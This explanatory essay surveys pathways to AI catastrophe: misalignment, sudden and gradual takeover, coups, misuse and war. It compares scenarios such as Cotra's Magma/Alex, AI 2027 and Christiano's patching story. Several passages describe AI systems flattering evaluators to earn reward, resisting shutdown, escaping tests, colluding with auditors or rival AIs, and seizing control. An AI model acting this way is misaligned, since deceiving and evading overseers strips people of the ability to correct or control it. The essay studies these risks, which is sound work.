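# How assumptions about deployment, incentives and competition shape the main pathways to AI catastrophe

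## What are the main pathways to an AI catastrophe, and what do they assume?

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which artificial intelligence helps to cause permanent harm to humanity as a whole. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes three such outcomes: the death of every human being, a collapse from which civilisation cannot recover, and a permanent loss of people's influence over their own future. People could lose that influence while living comfortably, without anyone dying. Evidence for one outcome is not necessarily evidence for another. For example, an AI-driven cyberattack that blacked out a continent would be a disaster, but people live in many places and in very different conditions, so anyone who argues that the blackout would lead to extinction still has to explain why nobody would survive.

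A pathway is a causal route from building and using AI to a catastrophe, described in enough detail that a reader can question each step. Accounts that end the same way can take very different routes. This is partly because writers expect different things of the technology, but also in large part because they assume different things about people: who deploys AI systems and with what powers, who gains from rushing, and how intensely rivals compete.

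### Misalignment and the six pathways

Some pathways begin with misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. This can happen because developers train modern AI systems rather than writing out their behaviour as rules. During training, the system attempts tasks, and developers score the attempts and adjust the system to make high-scoring behaviour more common.

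In outer misalignment, developers train a system on a badly chosen score. A police force that trains a system to lower the number of reported crimes may get one that discourages people from reporting them, because that is what the training rewarded. In inner misalignment, the score may be fine, but the system has learned some other goal that happened to earn high marks in training. For example, a system whose real goal is to stay switched on will behave well for as long as bad behaviour would get it switched off. A better score would fix the police system but might not help with the second system, which already scored well. Alignment hackability is the extent to which such short-term, case-by-case fixes are enough to keep AI systems behaving well.

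The main pathways are these:

- Sudden takeover. An AI takeover is an outcome in which AI systems with goals undesirable by human standards make the most consequential decisions about the future. In the sudden version a misaligned system shoots past human ability and gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overcome all opposition, before anyone can react.
- Takeover after wide deployment. Firms and governments hand more and more work to misaligned systems over a period of years, and people find that they can no longer take control back.
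- Gradual disempowerment. Human influence drains away as AI replaces people in the economy, the state and culture, and no system ever seizes power.
- Seizure of power by people. A small group uses AI that obeys it to take over a state. Even dictators have needed soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom might refuse; Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how AI workers loyal to one person would remove that check.
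- Mass misuse. Individuals or groups use AI to kill on a huge scale, for instance with an engineered disease. Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, make this harder to police, because no company stands between the user and the system.
- War. AI makes a war between states likelier, faster or more destructive.

The two takeover pathways differ in their takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level to far beyond it. A fast takeoff lasts days to months and a slow one lasts years. In an interview with the podcaster Rob Wiblin, recorded in October 2025, the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra put the sudden version at the far end of the range of opinion: developers crack superintelligence more or less by surprise, and people then stand to it as mice or ants stand to people. A slow takeoff leaves room for warning shots, small or medium-sized accidents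 that show AI systems to be dangerous before a catastrophe. So whoever tells the slow story owes an explanation of why people carry on regardless. (Writers have worked these two pathways up into at least seven distinct scenarios.)

### Who, if anyone, meant to kill

In a coup, a terrorist attack or a war, the AI may do exactly what its operators tell it. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) accounts for this by classifying omnicides, events in which all or almost all humans die, according to whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who. Its five categories are unintentional omnicide and omnicide intended by states, by institutions such as companies, by individuals, or by AI itself. Every possible case fits at least one category, and a case that fits several goes into the first that applies, in the order listed here.

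Each pathway has an illustrative story. In the story about unintentional harm, robots win legal rights, come to outnumber people as consumers and voters, and turn farmland over to solar panels because that pays better, and most people starve. In the story about states, governments give their drone fleets automatic red lines, and one violation sets off a cascade of counterattacks that leaders cannot call off without looking weak. In the third story, a robotics company at war with its own government releases a pathogen and tries to bargain using the vaccine. In the fourth, groups of people who want humanity gone rehearse their attack in a simulated world until they have corrected their mistakes. In the story about AI, a social-media system that has acquired a human-like wish to survive bribes and frightens an employee of another firm into handing over a more capable system, and the two systems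 take over the internet.

Critch and Tsimerman offer these stories only as possibilities, and the stories are not evidence that any of the events will happen. But they show that "AI catastrophe" covers several different problems. The drones, the company's robots and the terrorists' assistants all serve their owners, so completely solving misalignment would not prevent those three catastrophes. Critch and Tsimerman therefore say that each case needs different preventive measures.

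The taxonomy classifies the drone war as intentional killing because someone ordered the drones to kill, although no leader in the scenario wants humanity to die. (It borrows the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a murderer is also responsible for the deaths of bystanders.) This identifies who is responsible but does little to explain what went wrong, which was that governments let machines retaliate without human approval and voters punished leaders for backing down. The taxonomy also leaves out every ending in which people survive, including a permanent dictatorship and a humanity that is comfortable but powerless. Seeing where a pathway might be interrupted requires sorting pathways by the conditions they depend on as well as by who is responsible.

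### Deployment, incentives and competition

Deployment means putting an AI system to real use, either inside the company that built it (internal) or with customers and the public (external). Assumptions about deployment specify who uses which system and with what powers. Internal deployment matters as well as public release. Cotra pointed out to Wiblin that a company could use agents good at AI research to speed up its own work, creating new dangers before outsiders had seen the system.

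The same technology can also lead to very different outcomes. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five futures, and in two of them AI matches most people at most cognitive tasks. In one, people stay involved in most work and international standards keep systems mostly secure. In the other, firms push people out of most tasks, many lose their jobs, and the profits largely go abroad. The office built these futures to test policy and doesn't estimate how likely they are, so they show only that experts find both futures coherent.

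Assumptions about incentives specify who gains from speed and who bears the harm. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models N competing laboratories, each of which takes into account only one Nth of the danger that its own speed adds. With three laboratories, each ignores two thirds of the danger it adds.

Assumptions about competition cover how many rivals there are, how close they are to one another, and how much they can see of one another. A unipolar world has one dominant AI system or developer, and a multipolar world has several of comparable strength. Competitive pressure is the incentive to develop or deploy a risky system so as not to lose ground to a rival. It is only one possible reason to rush, since a company with no rival might still do so because it earns more that way and other people carry most of the risk.

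Rivals each have a selfish reason to hold back when a disaster would harm all of them, whoever caused it (a shared hazard). They might then settle into pacing, where AI capabilities grow only as fast as safety work advances. Whether they do depends heavily on how much they can see of each other's progress. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), models two firms whose new capabilities stay hidden until they deploy them. The longer the lag between developing a capability and deploying it, the bigger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it becomes to abandon mutual restraint.

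### Testing whether a pathway depends on an assumption

We can test whether a pathway depends on an assumption by changing that assumption, holding the rest of the story fixed, and retelling it step by step. The story may fail at an identifiable step, it may still end in catastrophe but later, with lower probability or with less damage, or it may not change at all. Sienicki and Sienicki make much the same distinction between assumptions that are essential to a pathway and those that affect only its likelihood or severity.

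The drone war pathway depends on a deployment assumption, that drones counterattack automatically, and hardly at all on how many rivals there are beyond two. If a human officer had to approve each counterattack, officers could refuse, and the scenario as written would no longer lead to war, even with the same fleets, tension and leaders afraid of looking weak. War might still follow if frightened officers approved everything. If the response stayed automatic and the number of hostile states rose to ten, war would start at least as easily.

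Dewar's *Assumption-Based Planning* describes an older version of this procedure, first developed for the military. It looks for assumptions that are both load-bearing (the plan's success rests on them) and vulnerable (events could overturn them). Such assumptions are a problem for a planner, but in a catastrophe pathway they are useful because they show where people could interrupt it. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability* instead uses a mathematical model to look for the uncertainties that flip the predicted outcome, while AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* recommends writing out a plausible future in which a policy is supposed to help and seeing where the policy runs into trouble.

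Blocking one pathway does not block the others. Assumptions can also depend on each other, and when they do, changing one while holding the rest fixed would produce a world that could hardly exist.

### Cotra's three assumptions

Few arguments suit the test better than one from 2022, because its author labelled the assumptions herself. Cotra, in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*, argued that misaligned AI is more likely than not to take over if three things all hold:

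1. Racing forward: AI companies aggressively train the most powerful models they can, and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity combined.
2. HFDT scales far: "human feedback on diverse tasks", which means training one large model on many kinds of work and rewarding it largely by human judgement, is enough to produce systems that can advance science by themselves, and then to go further.
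3. Naive safety effort: companies work hard on everyday good behaviour but take only the most basic and obvious precautions against a takeover.

She assumed racing and naive safety to find out what happens when nobody makes a special effort to prevent catastrophe. She did not present these assumptions as her beliefs.

In Cotra's story, a company called Magma trains a model called Alex on software, games, business advice and much else. Alex becomes a capable planner and comes to understand its own training, including the blind spots of the people who score it. Because those people are sometimes wrong, telling them what they want to hear sometimes earns more reward than honesty. Training therefore favours a model that tries to look good, which Cotra calls "playing the training game", over one that is straightforwardly honest.

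This does limited harm in the laboratory. Then Magma deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex to do research. The copies improve the chips and software they run on, and their work advances beyond what the staff understand. Soon people can score it only by crude measures such as rising profits. At some point, the copies can get more reward by seizing control of the rewards than by earning them. A model that ended up with some other goal would also achieve it better without human control, so the argument applies to both outer and inner misalignment. If Magma catches and punishes an early attempt, Alex may learn to wait for a better opportunity.

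Cotra argued that takeover is likely when all three assumptions hold. That argument doesn't establish how large the risk is if racing forward is dropped and the other two are kept, so it doesn't show that takeover would then be unlikely. The scenario has to be worked out again, and the result depends on what replaces the race.

If Magma stops for good before it builds a model that could defeat humanity, Alex still flatters its evaluators, because the feedback hasn't changed. But the copies never grow strong enough for a coup to be worth attempting. The result is a somewhat dishonest product, which Cotra compares to what people already put up with from advertisers and politicians. The catastrophe therefore depends on the assumption that Magma continues to build more powerful models. If Magma instead pauses for two years and then resumes with the same methods, the same events happen two years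 later. The pause helps only if somebody uses it to find better training or better checks, and in that case the assumption of a naive safety effort no longer holds either.

If Magma stops but a rival does not, the racing-forward assumption still holds for the rival. Cotra expected roughly this. She thought someone, perhaps an authoritarian government, would press on, and everyone else would feel some pressure to get there first. She also thought a real race could make the naive-safety assumption true in effect, because the least cautious developers would pull ahead. The two assumptions are therefore linked, and a world with careless developers but no race would be odd, though possible.

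It is less certain than it was in 2022 that companies will race forward. Fudenberg and Koh report that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for pacing AI development, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. Statements of support do not by themselves slow development, and each firm can still reason that a rival will press ahead if it stops. In his introduction to an interview with Cotra, Wiblin noted that every major AI company plans to use AI to make AI safe, but none has committed to devoting a particular share of its AI labour to that work. He added that companies may be unable to resist competitive pressure once AI is improving AI.

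Ending the race would also affect the other pathways, though unevenly. Axios' *First look* (2026) described an essay, co-written by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, which recommends that the United States and China agree to a verified slowdown and argues that more time would reduce the risks of loss of control, concentrated power and mass job loss. For concentrated power, the effect depends on how the slowdown is arranged. Under the essay's plan, several companies in several countries would advance slowly and openly, making it harder for a small group to be the only one with a decisive system, whereas a slowdown that left one secret project running would make it easier. Mass misuse would be the least affected. If an open-weight model that people have already downloaded is good enough to help make a pathogen, that pathway remains open even without a race.

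## How do fast and slow takeover scenarios differ in what they assume?

By 2021 there were at least seven detailed stories about how misaligned AI might take over, and it was hard to tell which of their disagreements were about the technology and which were about people. *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sorted the seven by whether AI capability jumps suddenly, whether one system takes over or many do, and whether the misalignment is outer or inner. A second study, published nine days later, examined what each story assumes about firms, governments and the AI systems themselves. In all seven, the systems are good at most things and can carry out long plans on their own.

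### The seven scenarios

In the classic fast scenario, the "brain in a box", a single system becomes superintelligent so quickly that the world around it still looks much like today's. Its goal may match a badly chosen training objective, such as maximising production, or be something arbitrary that it picked up in training. Clarke and Martin doubt that the difference matters much in practice, since either kind of system would seek power and be able to take it. It might matter early on, when people who understood the goal could perhaps bargain with the system by threatening that goal. The system would probably understand what people want and not care.

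In Andrew Critch's flash economy, a fast scenario, several AI systems become superintelligent within months because the key breakthrough leaks or its developers share it. The systems divide up the Earth and space to avoid fighting one another. In the first year, much of humanity gets free housing and food. By the second year, people depend on the machine economy and can't get past its defences. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen then gradually run out.

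In the other scenarios, progress is gradual. Two of them come from *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes them as "going out with a whimper" and "going out with a bang."

The whimper scenario assumes that trial and error works better for some goals than for others. A campaign can find out by experiment what makes a voter choose Alice, but not whether electing Alice would help create the society the voter wants. Machine learning makes people much better at pursuing goals they can measure quickly, and improves their pursuit of other goals much less. Profits rise while firms learn to manipulate their customers, and investors who want to do good are surrounded by advisers who convince them that they have. People correct the measures for a while, but the corrections eventually become too complicated for human reasoning, so people automate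 those too. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. Clarke and Martin give roughly even odds that the AI systems leave some people alive, though without much influence.

In the "bang" scenario of *What failure looks like*, inner misalignment produces systems that seek influence for its own sake, and tests for niceness mostly reward seeming nice. These systems make themselves useful until people could no longer recover if many of them failed at once. Such a failure would most likely happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems fail and the shock makes others fail, leaving influence-seeking systems that are too sophisticated to remove. The scenario also has a bloodless version, in which military leaders give an order one day and find that their automated army ignores it.

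Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) describes what we can call the patching scenario, in which people find each AI failure and penalise it. Early on, a financial adviser puts its client into a Ponzi scheme, a factory colludes with its auditors to report good quarterly results with no revenue behind them, and drones in a war game let the enemy take a city after making sure that the messages coming out of it look fine. People understand less and less of what the systems do, and come to judge them purely by results. Eventually the systems, whose only aim is that nobody ever reports a problem, seize the sensors and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene. Christiano didn't present this as his forecast. Compared with what he expected, alignment is somewhat harder in the story, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse.

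Critch's Production Web, in which automated companies simply maximise output, is similar to the patching scenario but harsher. The seventh story, Daniel Kokotajlo's soft takeoff leading to decisive strategic advantage, begins like the whimper scenario, but one system buys more computing power than the rest and improves itself faster until it can defeat everybody.

Clarke and Martin explain the order of the slow stories by comparing what a system is trained on to a window onto the world. The window is made of human ratings and figures such as GDP, and the system works to make the view look good. In the whimper scenario, the window is so wide that faking the view is very hard, and life keeps looking fairly good to people. The window is smaller in the patching scenario, and in Production Web it shows little except output. A system needs less ability to fake the view through a smaller window,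 so people lose control sooner. More accidents also happen along the way, and anyone telling such a story has to explain why people ignored them.

### AI 2027 and its rival AIs

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), the most famous scenario since then, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its AI research. By September 2027, OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 at about fifty times human speed and making a year's progress every week. Agent-4 is misaligned for much the same reason Cotra gave, which is that training rewarded it for looking honest, except in a narrow area where researchers could check its answers.

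The story then has two endings. In the race ending, OpenBrain continues development. The American and Chinese superintelligences negotiate an apparent peace between their countries that is really a deal between the two AIs. A robot economy spreads, and in 2030 the AI releases biological weapons that kill almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, the committee overseeing OpenBrain gives in to public alarm, restricts Agent-4 and brings in outside researchers. They discover that Agent-4 has been trying to align its successor to itself. They then shut Agent-4 down and build systems that may be less capable but are easier to understand.

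Lifland and his co-authors wrote the race ending of AI 2027 first, without aiming at any particular outcome. They found the slowdown ending harder to write because they were steering towards a good result. At publication, 2027 was only their single most likely year, and their medians ranged from 2028 to 2035.

*AI 2027* combines the rapid technical progress of a fast takeover scenario with the politics of a slow one. Capabilities jump within months, but the AI doesn't have to escape confinement and seize power, because two governments and then a whole economy give it power, each side afraid of what the other's AI will do.

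In a variant published by the AI Futures Project in early 2026, two American rivals trail OpenBrain by only a month, and Agent-4 fights its shutdown. The companies rush out their products. One system speeds up a hospital's software by removing a safety check, and four patients die. Its maker then more than doubles the share of computing power it devotes to safety. Another company ends up with an aligned system. Agent-4 escapes and persuades more than a dozen governments to run it, but it and a Chinese ally estimate that a takeover would have only a 10 percent chance of success. The AI systems therefore make a deal that leaves humanity with the Earth and a quarter of space.

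The extra rivals may not explain this milder ending. Close competition produced both the warning shot and the aligned competitor, but the scenario also assumes that alignment is slightly easier and the American government somewhat more competent, and either change might have been enough.

### Four characteristics

The second 2021 study compares the scenarios on four characteristics: competitive pressure, the capability a system needs to take over, alignment hackability, and crucial decisions, which are the particular choices by firms and governments that have to go wrong. The last two rows of the table extend the comparison to the newer stories.

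| Scenario | Crucial decisions | Competitive pressure | Capability needed for takeover | Alignment hackability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain in a box | Build the system; perhaps release it | Matters little after release, though a race may explain why anyone built it | Extreme: seize power from almost nothing | Irrelevant, as there is no time for fixes |
| Flash economy | Build the systems; leak or share the breakthrough | Strong, because the early benefits are huge | High, but the systems first build up their own infrastructure | Possibly high, but nobody has time to use it |
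| Whimper (*What failure looks like*, part 1) | Automate widely; respond poorly to warning signs | Fairly strong; few visible disasters to outweigh | Almost none, since people hand over power | Intermediate |
| Patching (*Another (outer) alignment failure story*) | Automate widely; answer small disasters only with patches | Enough to prevent a halt, but not to prevent patching | Moderate: hacking, and possibly drones, from inside the economy | Intermediate, but lower than in the whimper |
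| Production Web | Automate widely with little testing; ignore obvious signs | Very strong | Somewhat lower than in the patching scenario | Similar to the patching scenario, with less effort at fixes |
| Bang (*What failure looks like*, part 2) | Automate widely; carry on through worsening disasters | Strong | Lower still, because the systems strike during a crisis | Low |
| Soft takeoff to decisive advantage | One government or group concentrates research and gains a large lead | A strategic race for military or economic dominance | Very high: defeat rival AI systems too, but with large resources | Too low for the leader to align its system in time |
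| *AI 2027*, race ending | Keep going despite evidence of misalignment | Strong: a Chinese rival close behind | Very high, but with help from governments and a robot economy | Low: fixes improve appearances |
| Rival superhuman AIs | Rush products out; let an escaped AI into governments | Very strong: American rivals a month apart | More than the AI systems have, so they bargain | Varies from one company's system to another's |

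### What the slow scenarios have to explain

A scenario in which AI capability jumps suddenly needs few assumptions about how people respond. If a system goes from harmless to unbeatable in a few days, even wise governments, cautious firms and clever engineers make little difference, because they have no time to act. But the scenario requires two strong technical assumptions, that capability does jump this quickly and that the system can defeat the whole world while owning no factories, money or drones.

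The slow scenarios need neither assumption, but they have to explain why many firms and governments keep deploying dangerous systems for years. The second study's central finding is that assumptions about competitive pressure provide this explanation, in place of the jump. In the patching scenario, people remain able to shut down the automated economy for quite a long time, and many are frightened enough to want to. But no country can do it alone without giving up its military standing, and each has AI forecasts showing what would happen if it tried.

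The worse the warning signs look, the more pressure it takes to keep people deploying AI. In the "whimper" scenario, people really are getting richer and well-informed people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, so fairly ordinary commercial incentives may be enough. In the "bang" scenario, a law-enforcement system might start seizing resources to avoid being decommissioned, and it would take far stronger pressure to keep people buying such systems.

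The two studies rank the patching scenario differently. One puts its competitive pressure somewhat above that of the whimper scenario, because people carry on through more accidents, and the other puts it below, because people put so much more work into repairs. Both can be right if stopping and patching face different pressures. In Christiano's story, regulators happily add cameras and audits as long as this barely reduces American competitiveness, but they never come close to a halt. The story is therefore compatible with companies readily fixing faults, but evidence that they or their governments would stop would count against it.

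Competition also has to last only until people can no longer take back the work they have delegated to AI, after which even a treaty that ended all rivalry would come too late. Christiano told the podcast AXRP (2021) that once people have delegated their work to something like 100 billion AI "employees", they have no other way to get it done, the AI system could stop them from taking it back, and nearly everyone active in the world, almost all of them AIs, wouldn't want the change reversed.

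Slow and fast scenarios may be less fundamentally different than they look in the table. Christiano expected that with a fast enough takeoff, much the same problems would arise inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. He guessed that the patching scenario would take 3 to 30 years from when the world becomes noticeably strange to the end of the story, and he wrote it around the 3-year case. He thought a much slower version would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems.

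Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, told Axios in July 2026 that development should take "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year. If this deliberate slowdown worked, it would remove the sudden jump in capability, and with it the fast "brain in a box" scenario. It would not remove the slow "whimper" scenario, which needs no jump, unless people spent the decade learning to control systems whose work they can't judge.

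The scenarios also differ in how much they depend on crucial decisions. A scenario becomes less likely with each separate choice that has to go wrong, and more likely if it would still happen when people choose differently. *AI 2027* branches at one committee's decision, so a few better-informed people might change the outcome. The slow "whimper" scenario has no such vote and requires only the absence of a concerted effort against automation, which makes it both easier to believe and harder to interrupt.

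### Why partial fixes can be worse than none

If case-by-case fixes work at every level of capability, people correct each fault as it appears and end up with safe systems. If the fixes don't work at all, the result would probably be a run of small and medium-sized accidents that nobody could fix, and people might then stop until they had something better. The worst case, according to the second study, is that the fixes work on weak systems, people gain confidence and hand over more decisions, and the fixes fail only once the systems are powerful. A graph of how well things turn out against how far the fixes work would be U-shaped.

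The patching scenario shows how this might happen. After the Ponzi scheme, developers penalise any investment that later turns out to be fraudulent, and the advisers learn to avoid fraud that anyone would discover. After the false report, people audit the auditors. These are good fixes, and they make systems take into account what next year's investigation will find. But they all depend on extending what people can check, which people do slowly. Eventually people need AI watchdogs to tell them what to worry about. Some watchdogs always find nothing, while others always find something but can never explain it in terms a person could follow, so nobody can tell real alarms from false ones.

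Patching also reduces the number of warnings people get. *What failure looks like* points out that if people do well at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one.

According to the second study, existing methods in 2021 seemed to be leading towards the middle of the U, at least for outer misalignment, because the best workable approach was to train systems to make the world look good to human judges. The study was less definite about inner misalignment, which would also lead there if even fairly limited systems could hide the wrong goals.

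The argument is weakest on the optimistic left-hand side of the U, where people stop because nothing can be fixed. In the bang, hackability is low and disasters pile up as predicted, but people carry on because the pressure is so strong. Unfixable AI is therefore reassuring only if competition is mild enough to let people react, and only if the systems misbehave while they are still weak. If the factory and its auditor can plan far ahead, both would expect to be caught eventually and would wait, so very hard alignment would produce a long quiet period. Even real accidents might do more harm than good if they wreck the infrastructure or public trust that a response would need.

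### New scenarios from old ones

The second study varies these characteristics to produce several different scenarios. The simplest changes only the capability needed for takeover, making it very low. One system then takes over using a single ability or technology, such as exceptional skill at manipulation or a specific deadly weapon, although it is hardly more capable than its rivals. This scenario assumes that human society has some unusual weak point, rather than that somebody must concentrate a great deal of research in one place.

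The compounding disasters scenario is the patching scenario with very strong pressure, very bad decisions and very low hackability. Accidents are no longer mild enough to serve as warnings. An AI adviser misleads a government into terrible policies and public trust collapses, or autonomous weapons attack cities before anyone can destroy the weapons. Each disaster leaves society less able to handle the next, so the systems that finally take over need not be very capable. The study adds that fixes might even have been easy in this world, but the damage leaves no one in a position to try them. In *Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), a member of the AI-safety organisation Apollo Research also moves in this direction, giving up a version of *What failure looks like* as a default story about how AI would go wrong in favour of a more chaotic one.

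In automated war, states hand their drones, factories and surveillance to systems that pursue their operators' goals quite well but deal badly with one another. The systems misjudge their rivals and their own chances of winning, commit in advance to fighting, and can't be relied on to stand down. Military competition matters more here than economic competition, and the most important decision is to automate command. Hackability is low for an unusual reason, which is that testing one system, however thoroughly, is a poor way to find a fault that appears when hostile systems meet.

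### Nuclear weapons or fossil fuels

Would people really keep deploying something that might kill them? History offers two answers.

The history of nuclear weapons suggests that firms wouldn't keep deploying AI through worsening disasters. Most readers would find a novel unrealistic if the United States and the Soviet Union used the bomb in every war where it gave them a temporary advantage, and destroyed the world in the 1950s. Perhaps a story in which firms keep deploying AI despite such disasters should seem just as unrealistic.

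Survivors can mistake luck for restraint. The philosopher Anders Sandberg has suggested a rough check. If only luck got the world through the Cold War, near misses should look rare in the years with the most warheads, because in most histories where one occurred in those years, nobody would be left to record it. The record looks more like the opposite, which is mildly reassuring, though the Cold War is only one case.

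The history of fossil fuels suggests that people would keep deploying AI despite early signs of danger. Expecting the whole world to stop would be like expecting it to have stopped increasing its use of coal and oil in the 1960s, when the first plausible evidence of climate change appeared. The fuel was too useful, and most of the harm would come later and to other people.

AI would resemble nuclear weapons in the relevant way only if a smaller disaster of the same kind came first for people to learn from, the harm followed quickly from the mistake, and people were sure beforehand that deployment meant catastrophe. Nuclear weapons met these conditions only gradually. The United States used two of them within weeks of the first test, when nobody could retaliate in kind, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki became the precedent that other countries learned from.

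Whether fossil fuels or nuclear weapons are the better analogy depends on the scenario. Fossil fuels fit the whimper very well, because the profits come now and the harm is delayed, diffuse and disputed. The bang is closer to nuclear weapons, because its early failures are violent and easy to recognise. This makes the bang less plausible, since people would have to ignore the sort of evidence that has made them careful before. The brain in a box fits neither analogy. Its developers would suffer from their own mistake, which should make them cautious, but they would have no smaller disaster to convince them that the danger was real. A public already angry about unemployment could make restraint more likely in any of these scenarios.

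### How hard humanity is to overcome

Many takeover stories are vague about how the AI wins. Sceptics object that an AI would need more than intelligence. The number of scientific papers published each year has grown more than a hundredfold in about seventy years, with no obvious matching acceleration in scientific or economic progress, so adding many more researchers, even artificial ones, may speed up progress less than it does in these stories. New weapons also need factories, materials and testing, and the F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production. An AI that relied on hired helpers would have to keep them loyal, and governments could freeze its money.

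A much more intelligent designer might need fewer experiments, just as an expert needs fewer attempts than a beginner. This is plausible for some technologies, and an AI looking for a weapon would need only one such technology. But the brain-in-a-box scenario depends on how far thinking can replace testing, which nobody knows.

The objection is easier to answer in the slow scenarios, because the systems don't start from nothing. In the patching scenario, they already run the factories, the drones and the police when they turn on people. They still have to win, but against opponents who have forgotten how to do much of the work themselves. In the whimper, they don't have to fight. The objection is therefore strong against the brain in a box, weaker against the race ending of *AI 2027*, and almost irrelevant to the whimper.

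The minimum capability an AI system would need for a takeover is very uncertain. If conquest works like economic competition, a system would need a substantial share of the world's resources before it tried. But some political leaders have taken power starting with far less. Hitler controlled almost nothing in 1920 and ran a large part of Europe twenty years later, without being much more intelligent than the people he defeated.

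*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence) argues that most takeover stories assume a brilliant AI because they are written to persuade sceptics that AI could beat a reasonably competent civilisation. A much less capable AI might succeed if officials order a company to switch off its safety measures, if firms reject an alignment technique because it adds 2 percent to costs, or if enthusiasts openly help a visibly misaligned system. The post cites real blunders as evidence, including one at OpenAI, where a bug reversed the sign of a model's reward. Training then pushed the model to write the most sexually explicit text it could, and the staff, who were asleep, found out only when the run had finished.

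Stories like that show that able people make silly mistakes. They don't show that people would keep ignoring deaths, and a collection of blunders leaves out the ones somebody caught in time. The post lists *AI 2027* among scenarios with fairly competent humans, although one reader replied that Kokotajlo doesn't consider its American government competent at all. Another reader pointed out that, without runaway self-improvement, a bungled disaster would be much less likely to kill everybody. AI research relies on chip factories, power and working laboratories, and widespread chaos could shut those down while many people were still alive.

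## How does deployment decide where control could be lost?

How hard it would be for an AI system to take over depends partly on where it starts. A system that already runs factories starts with far more power than one confined to a secure test, and different people could notice if it goes wrong. A dangerous system can start acting in the world through four main routes.

### Four routes into the world

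A developer can release the system on purpose. Takeover after wide deployment and gradual disempowerment both depend on such a release, because they require AI to be doing a large share of the world's work. War also depends on it when the customer is an army. Millions of people see how a released product behaves, so customers, journalists and regulators would probably notice a fault that shows up in single conversations or transactions. They could easily miss a fault that shows up only across many of them, such as a slow drift in what people believe. By the time anyone is sure that such a fault exists, firms may be unable to manage without the product.

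The developer can also keep the system and use it inside the company to write code and run experiments. A sudden takeover would most naturally begin during this internal use, since a jump in capability would probably come from AI speeding up AI research. Internal use would also make it easier for people to seize power, because a few executives could control a system whose abilities nobody else knows about. Only the staff, using whatever monitoring they have built, could notice either threat in time.

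Sometimes the system escapes from a test, which Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, calls "unintentional deployment". The escape could start a sudden takeover if the system is capable enough, and is otherwise a warning shot. The developer may catch the escape, but if not, the first person to notice is likely to be whoever owns the computers the system reaches.

Finally, someone can steal the system, or its developer can publish it as an open-weight model. In either case, the developer can no longer monitor, correct or switch off every copy. The main risk is mass misuse, though a government that stole a model might also use it in a war or a coup. A good security team might notice a theft, but what people do with stolen or published copies may stay hidden until someone is harmed.

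Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, sort the same events by what the developers knew and allowed. They ask whether any single team was responsible for the system, whether that team failed to see how powerful or how misaligned it was, and whether it got out against the team's wishes. The remaining cases are deliberate deployments by people who are indifferent, malicious or confused. The two classifications divide events differently. For example, a company might deliberately release a system without realising that it is misaligned, and tighter laboratory security would not prevent that.

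Some cases don't fit fully into any of the four routes, because the system becomes dangerous only after it is in use. In one of Critch and Krueger's examples, a company deploys a powerful system that lacks some key ability, another group publishes an algorithm that provides it, and the system adopts the algorithm, so neither group built the dangerous system by itself. The system could also stay the same while people grow weaker, perhaps because a war has destroyed resources they would have needed to control it.

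### Why would anyone deploy a system that seeks power?

A technology that is hard to make safe doesn't necessarily hurt many people, because people may avoid using it. If engineers couldn't build reliable planes, people would mostly avoid flying, and nobody would buy a cleaning robot that killed cats. Failures are also expensive. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost an estimated $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. These incentives raise the question of why anyone would deploy an AI system that was going to seek power over them.

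Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues that useful systems are the ones to worry about. He imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees that are much cleverer than people. They would design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but they would seize power if that got them more of both. Scientists keep them locked up at first. Then a pandemic breaks out, and the chimpanzees could quickly design a vaccine. Political candidates who refuse their help start losing to those who accept it. People give the chimpanzees more and more work, in situations increasingly unlike the laboratory where they behaved well.

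Someone could deploy AI recklessly even if most developers were careful. As more organisations become able to build powerful systems, at least one is more likely to be overconfident or to care too little about harm to others. A system that would gain from having influence also has a reason to do well in tests, because good results get it deployed. Carlsmith doesn't think any of this makes reckless deployment inevitable. Drug companies compete hard to be first, but regulation and legal liability may be what keeps them from a race to the bottom on safety.

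He turned this into an argument with six premises, all about what will happen by 2070. The argument is about systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research or strategy. These systems also make plans and understand what they could gain from power over people. The probability he gives each premise assumes that all the earlier premises are true.

| Premise | Probability |
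|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that would not seek power if deployed are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
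| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential | 95% |

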